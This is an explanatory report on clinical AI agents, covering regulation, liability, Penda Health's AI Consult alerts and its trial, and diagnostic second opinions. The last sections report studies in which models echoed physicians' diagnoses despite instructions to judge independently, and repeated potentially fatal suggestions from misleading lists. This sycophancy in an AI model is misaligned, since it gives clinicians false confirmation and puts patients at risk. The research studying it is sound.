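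European law classes an AI system as high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a medical device that an outside body must assess. This covers much of the software that informs diagnosis or treatment. Europe has no equivalent of the American exemption for software that lets clinicians review the basis for its recommendations, so the same agent could be exempt from device regulation in the United States and high-risk in Europe.

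As passed in 2024, the Act applied these duties to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to 2 August 2028 at the latest. Emergency triage systems are on a separate list, with an original date of 2 August 2026 that the same proposal would move to 2 December 2027 at the latest. On either timetable, a hospital that buys a diagnostic agent in December 2026 can't yet assume that Article 14 shaped its design.

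Making doctors aware of automation bias is also a modest goal, because a hospital could teach every doctor about it and still have a department that follows 85% of wrong recommendations. Article 14 requires oversight to be *effective*, and a regulator could therefore ask for evidence of how reviewers behave, such as how often they follow wrong advice. That would be a much more useful test than a training certificate.

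### What Medicare pays a clinician to do

Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older Americans, pays for a yearly wellness visit to plan preventive care. *Trump's roadmap to paying for medical AI* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, clarified in its recent physician payment rule how AI could support these visits.

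Medicare's annual wellness visit suits an agent well because much of it is collecting information. CMS's *Annual Wellness Visit* lists the required elements, including a health risk assessment, medical and family history, current providers, and a written screening schedule. An agent could draft each one. But Medicare covers the visit only if it is performed by a physician, another qualified practitioner such as a nurse practitioner, or medical professionals under a physician's direct supervision. Software doesn't qualify, so one of these people has to conduct the visit using the drafts.

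Other elements leave less for an agent to do. The clinician has to look for cognitive impairment, using direct observation or reports from the patient, family and others. Advance care planning, which is optional for the patient, is by definition a conversation between clinician and patient. An agent could summarise a daughter's worries about her father's memory, but a person should still talk to him.

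The parts the agent prepared need careful review because an error in one can carry over to another. If the agent leaves a mother's breast cancer out of the family history, it may also draft the wrong screening schedule. The two documents will agree, so a clinician who compares them will find nothing wrong. Asking the patient about her family again would take a minute and might reveal the omission.

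In its November 2026 roadmap for clinical AI, which Bettelheim describes, CMS proposes a "better than today" standard for safety and effectiveness. It would start with lower-risk uses and allow more autonomy if the evidence supports it. The standard is a sensible way to decide whether to introduce an agent, since current care also harms people, but it doesn't settle who compensates a patient whom the agent harms. An agent that halves the number of missed diagnoses still misses some. Bettelheim lists liability among the questions that paying for more automation could raise.

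Payment could also affect how carefully clinicians review an agent's work. Bettelheim notes that Medicare may end up paying rates based on doctors' labour for services that now need much less of it. CMS could reasonably respond by cutting those rates. If it counts the time an agent saves but not the time a clinician needs to check its work, the new rates will cover only the clinician's approval.

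### The American Medical Association's four questions

The American Medical Association (AMA), the main US professional body for doctors, spent much of 2026 defining what agents may do. In August it published a framework on the physician's role, in which it insists that doctors remain central to patient care, as Owens (2026) reported in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*. The AMA's *Who can be licensed as a physician?* states that its policy also rules out medical licences for AI.

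The AMA's framework for agentic AI followed in October. Its principle is that an agent may carry out clinical functions only if it is backed by evidence and continues to perform well. Vaidya (2026), in *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare*, reports that the framework's four questions concern which tasks an agent may perform, in which situations, and who is accountable for its actions.

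Sorting tasks by their worst plausible error already specifies the task and the situation for routine blood-pressure renewals. To answer the AMA's questions, the hospital would also have to name someone responsible for renewals that go wrong. This is useful because a hospital can classify every task correctly and still leave nobody responsible for the results.

The AMA can't compel a hospital to answer its questions, although lawyers may cite a professional body's standards as evidence of good practice. The AMA also has an interest in the outcome, since it represents the people whose jobs and legal exposure are at stake. Muoio (2026), in *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*, reported that at the end of October the AMA set out in more detail how different parties should share responsibility for failures.

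A background report for an AMA meeting in May explains why doctors want the question of responsibility settled. The Digital Medicine Society's *From Benchmark to Bedside* (2026) notes that legal and professional standards still hold physicians responsible for decisions informed by AI. It argues that "human in the loop" describes a person's position in the workflow and doesn't guarantee oversight. Clinicians need time, information and the authority to override the agent, and in many current deployments they don't consistently have all three. The FDA's fourth condition helps with information, and the AI Act helps with information and authority, but neither sets a minimum amount of time.

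### If the patient sues

In an American malpractice case, the patient generally has to show that the doctor's care fell below the standard of a reasonably competent doctor in the same circumstances, and that this caused the harm. An agent's advice doesn't set that standard. A doctor who follows wrong advice is still to blame if a competent colleague would have caught the error, and overriding correct advice isn't automatically negligent if the decision was reasonable given what the doctor knew.

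Few verdicts so far seem to depend on a clinician's use of an AI agent. The Digital Medicine Society's discussion of accountability links to a lawsuit against Prenuvo, a company that sells whole-body MRI scans, but the patient in that case claims that a radiologist overlooked signs of disease. Experiments with mock jurors give a better idea of how ordinary people might judge a dispute over AI advice.

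For *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer gave 2,000 American adults a story in which an AI system advised a doctor and the patient came to harm. The researchers varied whether the system recommended standard care and whether the doctor accepted its advice. Participants judged the doctor more favourably for accepting advice to give standard care than for rejecting it, but doctors who rejected unusual advice and gave standard care got no similar benefit.

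In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues, 2025), 1,334 participants read about a radiologist who had overlooked either a brain bleed or lung cancer. For the brain bleed, about 56% sided with the patient when no AI was involved. This rose to 73% when an AI system had found the bleed and the radiologist had disagreed with it. When the AI had also missed the bleed, the figure was 50%, which wasn't significantly different from the result without AI. The lung cancer cases followed the same pattern, at about 65% without AI, 79% when the AI had found the cancer and 64% when it had missed it.

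So a doctor who overrides an agent that turns out to be right probably looks worse in court than one who never had an agent, while making the same error as the agent offers little protection. These participants didn't hear expert witnesses or deliberate as a jury, and the second experiment involved AI that reads scans. A conversational agent could strengthen the effect, because the record might contain a clear, well-argued paragraph that the doctor ignored.

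Courts also see a biased sample of overrides. Suppose an agent raises 100 alarms, 10 of them correct, and a doctor dismisses them all. The 90 correct dismissals spare patients unnecessary tests and never lead to a lawsuit. A jury hears about only one of the 10 wrong dismissals. Bernstein and colleagues found that participants judged the radiologist less harshly when they learned how often the AI was wrong. A hospital that knows its agent's false-alarm rate can help its doctors in court, and a short note explaining why the doctor disagreed should also help. Without that protection, some doctors will follow advice they doubt because it is legally safer, which defeats the purpose of having them review it.

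### Should control or the signature decide?

One view is that liability should follow control, so that whoever could most easily have prevented an error pays for it. Suppose the woman on apixaban suffers kidney damage after her doctor relies on the February result. The vendor designed the agent to answer without listing the hospitals it had searched. Her hospital decided which outside records to connect. The doctor could see the result was months old but didn't ask for a new one. All three had some control, and making the doctor pay for everything would give the other two little reason to improve.

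The doctor has even less control over faults in the software. When Scout's search component failed after its only check for evidence, Duke's developers could fix it for every user, while a doctor could at best have spotted individual bad answers.

Supporters of holding the signing clinician responsible reply that the patient needs someone identifiable to answer for the decision. Dividing responsibility can leave an injured person to sue three parties who each blame the others. The clinician may also be the only one who has met the patient, and the prospect of a lawsuit is a reason to read carefully. These are good arguments for keeping the clinician answerable for some errors. They are much weaker for an omission that the clinician could have found only by rereading the entire chart, because fear of a lawsuit doesn't give the clinician the missing time or information.

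The better rule is probably to hold clinicians to what a competent colleague could have caught with the same screen and time. The hospital should answer for the screen and the schedule, and the vendor for defects in the product. So that patients don't have to work out who was responsible, the law could let them claim the full amount from the hospital, which would then recover a share from the vendor. Hospitals are also better placed than individual doctors to demand error rates and repairs in a contract.

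Small practices can't negotiate like that. SBA Office of Advocacy (2026), the federal office that speaks for small businesses, told the health department that small healthcare providers were worried about liability and wanted clarity on "safe harbor" protections, which shield people who meet set conditions. Such a rule could reassure doctors who review carefully but still make an honest mistake. Its conditions would need to concern the quality of the review, because if ticking a box were enough, the rule would also protect cursory approvals that catch no errors.

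Europe is shifting some of the liability to makers. A new product liability directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured patient will have to show a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but won't have to prove that the maker was careless. Courts may also presume the defect or the link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Patients can still bring malpractice claims against clinicians, so they may be able to sue both the maker and the clinician.

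A rule that assigns responsibility by signature fails when nobody signs. *At CTA event, federal health officials outline AI ambitions* (Landi, 2026) describes a debate over autonomous care that used Utah's AI prescription refills as the example. If no clinician approves a refill, the company or clinic that runs the system is the obvious party to answer for it. A state that permits such refills should require that party to accept liability and carry insurance before the first patient uses the system.

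## Placing the agent in the workflow

An agent's warning does little for a patient if it arrives after she has left with the wrong medicine, even when it is clear who is responsible for the decision. Clinicians can act on advice only while they can still change the decision, and they soon stop reading advice that is rarely worth the interruption. So a hospital has to decide when the agent should give advice and which problems are serious enough to interrupt a clinician.

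Penda Health, which runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, has explained in unusual detail how it made these choices. Its clinics see more than 1,000 patients a day. Clinical officers provide most of the care. They have three years of academic training and a year of supervised practice, and they treat patients of every age with almost any complaint. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda built AI Consult, a tool that checks these clinicians' work for errors, and what happened when half of them got it.

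### From a button to a background check

Penda first tried decision support in 2019 and 2020, without AI, by adding decision trees to the EHR that reminded clinicians of the guidelines for some common conditions. Within a year, adherence to guidelines rose from 40%, the national baseline, to over 90%, although Penda was also working on quality in other ways. But the reminders covered only situations for which somebody had written a rule.

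In February 2024, Penda launched a version of AI Consult that used a language model to give clinicians feedback on request. The clinician clicked a button during the visit and chose whether to get feedback on the notes, the treatment plan or the whole visit. An early audit of 100 cases found no harmful advice, but clinicians used the tool in only about 60% of visits.

That is a reasonable figure for an optional tool. But asking for help meant breaking off from the patient, and clinicians are most likely to ask when they are unsure. A clinician who is confidently wrong has no reason to click the button. Penda also found many cases in which clinicians asked for feedback, received correct advice and didn't follow it, so getting everyone to click wouldn't have been enough.

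The second version, from January 2025, checks every visit without waiting for a request. The EHR sends the record so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o at five stages: the vital signs and main complaint, the notes on history and examination, the tests, the diagnosis, and the treatment. Each call starts a new conversation with instructions for that stage, including local context and worked examples. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action:

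- **Green** means no concerns and appears as a tick.
- **Yellow** means a moderate concern and appears as a bell, which the clinician can open or ignore.
- **Red** means a safety-critical problem and appears as a pop-up. The clinician has to acknowledge it before continuing, but can then leave the decision unchanged.

In one case, a clinician prescribed metronidazole, an antibiotic, and rehydration salts for a 17-month-old with watery diarrhoea. AI Consult returned a red alert because the stool test had found no parasites and nothing else in the record justified the metronidazole. The clinician removed the antibiotic and kept the salts.

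### Faults in the early designs

Penda first planned to call the model when the clinician sent the patient to another room, such as the laboratory or pharmacy. In testing, this was too late, because the clinician had often already told the patient what would happen next, and going back on that was awkward. Penda instead called the model whenever the clinician finished typing in an important field and moved to another. By then there is enough text to check, and the patient is usually still in the room.

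This meant clinicians could get stuck in a cycle of pop-ups about work they hadn't finished. A clinician might be halfway through the notes when a red alert appeared about the previous stage. Clicking to acknowledge it moved the cursor out of the notes, which the software treated as finishing them. The software then sent the half-written notes to the model, which could return another red alert because so much was missing. Engineers fixed this so that acknowledging an alert no longer triggered a call to the model.

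The interface originally showed only red alerts. Penda added the yellow bell because many useful suggestions weren't serious enough for a pop-up. It added the green tick because clinicians couldn't tell whether the check had found nothing or was still running, so they waited.

Slow responses became a serious problem only after the launch. Penda's staff observed clinicians in every clinic and found that many were getting feedback too late, because response times rose sharply with the number of simultaneous calls. Engineers rewrote the code and brought the average response time to under three seconds. Clinicians at Stanford or Duke may accept 20 or 40 seconds for an answer they have asked for, but a clinician who hasn't asked for anything will continue without waiting. Penda valued speed enough to choose GPT-4o over slower reasoning models that might have handled difficult cases better.

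Some of the remaining faults arose because the alerts didn't fit local practice. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) mentions alerts about missing blood pressure readings for children, which Penda doesn't routinely take. Other faults arose because some clinicians wrote up their visits afterwards, so a patient could already have collected a drug before AI Consult had anything to check. No trigger can fix that, so Penda had to coach these clinicians to write their notes during the visit.

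### Where to set the red threshold

The hardest design choice was which problems should trigger a red alert. Suppose 50 of 1,000 visits contain a serious error. A sensitive check catches 45 of them but also flags 10% of the other 950 visits, so it produces 140 alerts, 95 of them false. A check with a higher alert threshold catches only 35 errors but flags just 2% of the other visits, so it produces 54 alerts, 19 of them false.

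The stricter check can lead clinicians to fix more errors, even though it misses ten more than the sensitive one. About two-thirds of its alerts are right, compared with a third of the sensitive check's, and clinicians notice this. If they act on 80% of the stricter check's alerts and 40% of the sensitive one's, they fix 28 errors with the stricter check and 18 with the sensitive one.

Penda set its thresholds by describing them to the model in plain language and giving examples. In early tests, red alerts appeared far too often for gaps in the patient's history. The missing details were reasonable to ask for, but recording them all would have required much longer notes than Penda's clinicians had time to write. Under the revised instructions, red is reserved for omissions that matter to the decision, such as no abdominal examination in possible appendicitis. A missing sexual history in someone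 with a mild sore throat should not trigger a red alert. Penda kept a strict rule for notes with no vital signs at all, because clinicians need them to choose tests and make a diagnosis.

Thresholds written in plain language are quick to change, but mistakes in them are easy to overlook. The published instructions for checking vital signs list a breathing complaint with no recorded breathing rate or oxygen level as a reason for yellow, then a few lines later as a reason for red. One of the examples, a four-year-old with a cough and difficulty breathing, is rated red, so the model may usually have got this right. In ordinary software, a programmer would probably have had to resolve the conflict.

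### Alert fatigue

Penda had good reason to worry about too many alerts. AI Consult returned 155,450 responses over 20,589 visits, or about 7.5 per visit. If each had been a pop-up, a clinician seeing 20 patients a day would have had to dismiss about 150. Even with the three colours, 45% of visits at the start of the rollout began with a red result in at least one category, or about nine in 20.

In older alert systems, doctors override up to 95% of mandatory drug-interaction alerts and often leave the required justification blank or type something arbitrary, according to research reviewed in *Reducing Prescription Errors Through Information Intervention* (Shao, Choudhary and Majumdar, 2026). A doctor may override an alert because it is wrong, because it repeats an earlier one, or because the benefit to this patient outweighs the risk, so the override rate does not by itself measure alert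 fatigue.

Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, looked for a better measure of alert fatigue in 22 systematic reviews. Only one defined how to measure it, and that review used the number of alerts as a proxy. Only three reported how often overrides were appropriate.

Alert fatigue and underestimating a danger call for different remedies. Ray and colleagues describe a study in which drug-interaction alerts had the highest rate of inappropriate overrides but not the highest rate of overrides overall. If the doctors had dismissed everything out of fatigue, the override rates should have been similar for all types of alert. They may instead have underestimated the danger of interactions. In that case, a hospital should explain the danger more clearly, and cutting the number of alerts could remove some that patients need.

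Ray and colleagues recommend first measuring how often clinicians respond appropriately to alerts, then watching for a significant and lasting fall. If reviewers find that clinicians responded appropriately to 80 of 100 sampled alerts in January but only 60 of 100 in June, fatigue is a likely explanation, though changes in staff or in the alerts could also cause the drop.

Asking clinicians whether they feel fatigued is easier but can mislead. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, a qualitative study, one participant reported no fatigue because the hospital's alerts were so ineffective that staff didn't rely on them. Participants also described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared as they opened a chart, because they had opened it to do something else. Penda avoids this problem by waiting until the clinician leaves a field before showing an alert.

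A hospital can also warn clinicians without interrupting them. Shao and colleagues analysed a randomised experiment on HealthPlix, India's largest electronic records platform for doctors, with about 1,700 doctors and 2.81 million prescriptions. When doctors in one group prescribed two drugs with a major interaction, the software highlighted it on the prescribing screen. The doctors could change the prescription or carry on without responding. They made 8.6% fewer of these errors than doctors who saw no highlights. At first they mostly removed drugs that the software had flagged, but over time they also avoided dangerous combinations from the start, including some the software had never shown them. The researchers found no loss of productivity.

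This is good evidence for something like Penda's yellow bell, but weaker evidence against pop-ups, because the comparison group had no warnings and one of the three authors works for HealthPlix. An 8.6% reduction leaves most of the errors in place, and major interactions can kill. Interrupting the clinician still seems right when a danger is severe and likely to be real, with quiet prompts for everything else.

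### The "left in red" rate and shadow mode

Penda used a single number, the "left in red" rate, to track whether clinicians were acting on the most serious alerts. It is the share of visits in which the final check was red in at least one category. If a clinician acknowledges a red alert and changes nothing, the visit stays red. When a clinician changes the prescription, AI Consult checks it again, and the result will probably turn yellow or green if the change solved the problem. A high rate could mean that clinicians aren't seeing the alerts, aren't reading them, or are reading them and disagreeing.

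The rate means little without a comparison group, because some problems disappear as a clinician completes the record, and AI Consult would otherwise get credit for correcting them. Penda ran AI Consult normally for half the clinicians and in shadow mode for the rest. In shadow mode, the agent runs on live cases and the software logs its output without showing it to clinicians. In the shadow group, 45 to 50% of visits started red but only about 40% ended red, although nobody had seen an alert.

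In the first month, both groups left 35 to 40% of visits in red, so showing clinicians the alerts had made almost no difference. Penda's staff reviewed the red alerts and judged them generally good. According to OpenAI, clinicians often ignored them because they didn't realise how important the alerts were.

In March, Penda began what it called active deployment. In training sessions, clinical leaders went through real cases in which a red alert had improved a patient's care. Each clinic had a peer champion, a respected colleague who used the tool well and coached others weekly. Penda also sent clinicians their own left-in-red rates and their rank among colleagues, which surprised many of them. The left-in-red rate in the AI group then fell to 20%, while the shadow group's stayed at about 40%.

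Coaching probably explains much of the change, but perhaps not all. Penda was also making AI Consult faster and more reliable around this time, and early in the first month red alerts hadn't always been visible. Because Penda coached the whole AI group at once, the effect of coaching can't be separated from the effects of better software or clinicians' growing familiarity with the tool. Coaching half the clinics a month before the rest would have helped to distinguish them.

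The average also hides large differences between clinicians. Those at the best tenth percentile went from leaving 20% of visits in red to leaving none. Those at the worst tenth percentile got worse again towards the end, and Korom and colleagues suspect they had largely stopped engaging with the tool.

Clinicians also seem to have learned from the alerts. The share of visits that started red fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group, while it stayed at 45 to 50% in the shadow group. If the AI group had corrected the same proportion of its initial mistakes as the shadow group, it would have left about 30% of visits in red. It left only 20%, presumably because clinicians acted on the alerts. On this rough calculation, making fewer initial mistakes and acting on the alerts each account for about half of the gap between the groups.

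### What the 2025 study found

Penda and OpenAI studied the rollout in 15 clinics from 30 January to 18 April 2025. Within each clinic, Penda randomly gave half the clinicians access to AI Consult. The analysis covered 106 clinicians, 57 with access and 49 without. The paper reports 39,849 visits, but its two groups add up to 39,579, a difference too small to affect the findings.

To measure the quality of care, 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits. They didn't know which clinicians had AI Consult or that the study was about an AI tool. They scored the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as a clinically meaningful error. The main analysis covered the period from 1 March, after coaching began.

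| Type of error | Reduction in the first month | Reduction from 1 March | Approximate error rate from 1 March, without and with AI Consult |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 17% | 32% | 28% and 19% |
| Tests | 14% | 10% | 35% and 31% |
| Diagnosis | 6%, not significant | 16% | 35% and 29% |
| Treatment | 4%, not significant | 13% | 57% and 49% |

The rates in the last column are derived from the relative reductions and the number of visits needed to avoid one error, about 18 for diagnosis and 14 for treatment. At Penda's 400,000 visits a year, this would mean about 22,000 fewer diagnostic errors and 29,000 fewer treatment errors. About half of all patients would still have errors in their treatment, by these raters' standards.

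When the researchers adjusted for differences between clinicians, clinics and patients, the results for diagnosis and treatment barely changed, but the smaller effect on tests was no longer statistically significant.

Two physicians independently rated 1,387 of the visits, and they often disagreed. On whether a visit contained an error, their agreement ranged from 0.22 to 0.29 on the kappa scale, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This casts doubt on the error rates, and therefore on the figures of 22,000 and 29,000. It casts less doubt on the comparison between the groups. The raters didn't know who had used AI Consult, so random disagreement would tend to hide a real difference rather than create a false one.

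If the raters shared a preference for fuller notes, that would be a bigger problem, because they saw only the record. AI Consult prompted clinicians to write more, and by the end their notes had a median of 600 characters, compared with 490 in the other group. Some of the improvement in history-taking may therefore be better documentation. The improvement in prescribing is harder to explain this way, because removing an unnecessary antibiotic changes what the patient takes. Raters found inappropriate medicines in 52% of visits with AI Consult and 59% without. Fuller notes could make doubtful prescriptions look justified, but they probably don't account for the whole difference.

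OpenAI supplied the model, funded the study, selected the physician raters and took part in the analysis and writing. Seven of the 18 authors worked for OpenAI and ten for Penda, so nearly all worked for an organisation with an interest in a good result. Random assignment and blinded ratings limit how much that interest could affect the findings. The researchers published their analysis code but couldn't release the patient data, so outsiders can't repeat the analysis.

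Patients in the AI group didn't report feeling significantly better than those in the other group. When Penda called eight days after the visit, 3.8% of the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other group. Fewer than 40% of patients answered, and the study had too few patients to reliably detect a difference this small. How patients feel is also an imperfect measure of the quality of their care, since most minor infections clear up anyway. Patients who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to look for care elsewhere (7.9% against 12.3%), perhaps because they had come for medicine and got it.

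Visits also took longer with AI Consult, at a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it. Most of the difference came from visits in which AI Consult ran many checks, which suggests that clinicians spent the extra minutes responding to them. The extra time may be worthwhile, but a busy clinic would have to fit it into its schedule.

Staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the study, seven in the AI group and five in the other. In three of the five, shadow mode had logged red alerts that might have prevented the problem if the clinician had seen and followed them. One of these patients, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat, died. Penda had no obligation to show an unproven tool's alerts to everyone, and these patients received the usual care. But a hospital that uses shadow mode should decide beforehand whether anyone will watch the hidden alerts, and which of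 them would justify contacting the clinician.

In three of the seven reports from the AI group, AI Consult had produced alerts that would probably have prevented or reduced the harm. One of these reports concerned an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen who died during the first month. Several red alerts had recommended oxygen and another check of the child's breathing, but Penda wasn't yet recording acknowledgements, so nobody knows whether the clinician saw them. In another three reports, AI Consult missed problems such as a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy.

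None of the reports found that the agent's advice had caused harm. That is reassuring about dramatic errors, but reports are unlikely to capture small ones. A patient who loses a useful drug because of a wrong alert may just recover more slowly, and nobody would file a report.

### Compliance or judgement

Penda's pressure on clinicians to clear red alerts can reduce under-reliance while increasing over-reliance, because the left-in-red rate doesn't distinguish justified disagreements from ignored warnings. Suppose two clinicians each get 100 red alerts, of which 90 are right and ten are wrong. The first fixes the 90 real problems and leaves the other ten cases alone, for a left-in-red rate of 10%. The second changes all 100 decisions, for a rate of zero, and so ranks higher despite making ten patients' care worse.

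Penda's clinicians did get wrong alerts. One complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections even after recording that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep any medicine down. Another reported getting a red alert for incomplete treatment after giving a single immediate dose. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a later randomised trial that found no significant difference in treatment failure. Experts judged about 4% of 1,000 red-alert outputs from that trial unsafe or inappropriate. A clinician who never ends a visit with a red alert showing has probably gone along with a few wrong ones.

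A clinician can also clear an alert without improving the patient's care. If AI Consult returns red because a feverish child's record doesn't mention neck stiffness, a possible sign of meningitis, the clinician can examine the child's neck or just type that it is normal. Either will clear the alert, because the model reads only the record. There is no evidence that Penda's clinicians recorded findings they hadn't checked, but both practices would likely lead to longer notes and fewer red results.

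The colours partly matched blinded ratings of care for diagnosis and treatment, but not for tests. Raters found diagnostic errors in 46% of visits that ended with a red result for diagnosis, 35% of those that ended yellow and 21% of those that ended green. For treatment, the figures were 68%, 54% and 34%, so raters saw no meaningful error in about a third of the treatments left in red and did see one in about a third of those that ended green. For tests, the error rates were 29% for red, 33% for yellow and 31% for green, so pressing clinicians to clear red alerts about tests may have added clicks without any benefit.

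The pressure probably did more good than harm for diagnosis and treatment at Penda, because errors were common, most alerts were right, and clinicians had been ignoring them. The physicians who found fewer errors in the AI group didn't look at the left-in-red rate, so clinicians couldn't have earned those ratings just by turning red results green. If the false-alarm rate stays the same in a hospital where clinicians make fewer mistakes, a larger share of alerts will be wrong, and the same pressure could easily do harm.

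*Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, a 2026 review, advises managers to look beyond a single override rate to clinicians' reasons and the effects on patients. Penda could do this without giving up its coaching. Clinicians could respond to a red alert by choosing "disagree" and briefly explaining why, and a senior colleague could review a sample of these responses. Justified disagreements would no longer count against the clinician, and frequent ones would show Penda which thresholds to change.

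## Getting a second opinion: who goes first

AI Consult always goes second, because it needs a clinician's notes to check. But a doctor who asks an agent for a second opinion can form a view before or after reading the agent's answer, and can choose whether to tell the agent that view.

### Why agreement can mean so little

People who see an answer before working out their own tend to end up close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. A doctor who reads "heart failure" first will start there, notice the findings that fit, and perhaps stop before thinking of the patient's blood-pressure drug.

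Language models do something similar for different reasons. If the doctor's list of diagnoses is in the context window, those diagnoses become more likely to appear in the answer. Training probably adds to this, because developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to rate agreement favourably. Researchers call the resulting tendency to agree with the user "sycophancy".

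Moving towards someone else's opinion can be reasonable. If a good cardiologist suspects heart failure, a family doctor should take that seriously. The mistake is to adopt the cardiologist's view and then count the agreement as extra evidence, when only the cardiologist has really assessed the case.

Suppose a doctor and an agent each judge whether 1,000 patients with swollen ankles have heart failure, and each is right 80% of the time. In the first column below, they judge independently. In the second, the agent is given the doctor's answer first, repeats it in half the cases and judges the other half independently.

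| | Independent | Agent repeats the doctor half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 640 | 720 |
| Both wrong | 40 | 120 |
| They disagree | 320 | 160 |
| Chance that an agreed answer is right | 94% | 86% |
| Doctor's 200 errors that a disagreement exposes | 160 | 80 |

The agent is still right 80% of the time in the second column, so a hospital that tested only its accuracy would find nothing wrong. But the agent now agrees with the doctor in 84% of cases instead of 68%, and each agreement is weaker evidence that the doctor is right. If the agent repeated the doctor every time, its second opinion would add no information.

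Keeping the two opinions apart doesn't make them fully independent. If the agent and the doctor treating the woman on apixaban both know only her February kidney result, they can separately conclude that her kidneys are fine and both be wrong for the same reason.

### Two trials with the same six cases

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial from late 2023 that randomly assigned 50 physicians to use either their usual resources alone or those resources plus GPT-4. They had an hour to work through up to six written cases. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who didn't have it. Goh and colleagues concluded that access to a strong model was not enough to improve physicians' reasoning.

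One explanation was that the physicians didn't know how to prompt the model. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tried to remove that problem by writing the instructions themselves. They customised a GPT-4 system to analyse a case, compare its analysis with the physician's, and discuss the differences. Between December 2024 and January 2025 they tested it on 70 American physicians, using the same cases and scoring as the earlier trial. Nearly all the physicians were in internal medicine, and 39 were still in specialist training.

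The researchers randomised whole sessions of up to five people, which left the groups uneven. The 27 physicians in the AI-first group pasted each case into the system and could read its five diagnoses and seven suggested next steps before giving their own answers. The 43 in the AI-second group first answered with ordinary resources such as Google and the reference site UpToDate. They then pasted in the case and their answers, read the output, and either kept or revised their answers.

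The system was also supposed to write a synthesis in the form of a table. It would list each diagnosis, whether it came from the physician, the AI or both, and a short critique of the evidence. The AI-second group was meant to get this table immediately, while the AI-first group could ask for it. Graders who didn't know which group an answer came from then scored 254 completed cases.

| | Average score |
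|---|---|
| Physicians with ordinary resources only | 75% |
| AI second | 82% |
| AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87 to 90%, depending on the calculation |

Both orders clearly beat ordinary resources. The three-point gap in favour of AI first was not significant, with a plausible range from about two points in favour of AI second to nearly eight in favour of AI first. Everett and colleagues designed the trial to detect a ten-point difference, so order may still have a smaller effect.

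The 75% baseline comes from the AI-second group's own first answers. These physicians got a second look at each case as well as the AI's opinion, and some people improve just by looking again. No group looked twice without the AI, so the trial can't separate the two effects. The AI-first group answered only once, so this problem doesn't affect it.

The AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the part of the score closest to what would happen to a patient, and this difference was statistically significant. The result is a little less certain than it sounds, because the researchers used a simple test that treats every case as independent, although each physician contributed about four. Still, it does not support the common advice that the doctor should go first.

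When the AI gave its opinion second and physicians then read its output, scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of the 146 cases and fell in 12.

Everett and colleagues credit the collaborative design for the improvement over the 2024 trial. The two trials are comparable in some respects, since physicians without AI scored almost the same in both, and so did the AI alone. But 32% of the earlier participants had never used generative AI, compared with 8% of the later ones, and the later physicians all had to enter each case into the system. The synthesis can't explain all of the improvement, because the system failed to show it in about a tenth of the AI-second cases. The later trial shows that doctors can benefit from a model this strong, but not which part of the design was responsible.

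### Whether the AI's opinion was its own

The system had instructions to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answers. During the sessions, the trial's facilitator noticed that it didn't seem to be doing so.

The researchers then checked 58 cases, 29 from each group, covering two of the six patients. They compared the AI's supposedly independent list with the three diagnoses of a physician in the AI-second group. The AI's list included all three diagnoses in 48% of cases when it had that physician's answers and in 3% when it didn't. For next steps, overlap was complete in 52% and 24% of cases, respectively. The check was small and planned only after the researchers had seen the transcripts, but the gap in diagnoses is unlikely to be due to chance.

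Almost all the physicians in both groups said that seeing the AI's recommendations made them more confident in their own diagnoses. In the AI-second group, some of that confidence must have come from seeing their own ideas repeated in the AI's response.

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) measured the same effect on a larger scale in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*. They tested eight models in 21 configurations on 61 difficult published cases. They gave each model the case alone first, then with an expert's list of diagnoses that included the right one, and separately with a plausible list that left it out.

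The expert's list made the models 20.4 percentage points more likely to include the right diagnosis. Some of this was simply copying, since the answer was on the list. The misleading list made them 5.4 points less likely to include it, but the average hides large differences:

| Model | Change after a misleading list |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29.8 points worse |
| GPT-5 without extended reasoning | 10.4 points worse |
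| GPT-5 with more reasoning | 1.7 to 4.4 points worse |
| Gemini 3 Pro, high reasoning | No measurable change |

The misleading lists also included harmful next steps, which clinicians had graded by severity. GPT-4o repeated 78% of the potentially fatal ones, GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting repeated 26%, and Gemini 3 Pro repeated 11%. Even a model that repeats 11% of a doctor's potentially fatal suggestions would be a weak safeguard, though that rate is a big improvement and the models of December 2026 are newer still.

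Two remedies worked in these experiments. Telling the model that the clinician was unsure recovered the accuracy lost to misleading lists in the three models tested, and kept the benefit of good lists. Running a model 20 times and keeping only the next steps that appeared in more than half the answers cut the average rate at which models repeated potentially fatal suggestions from 32% to 5%. The second remedy takes 20 times as much computing, and the wait could be a problem during a visit.

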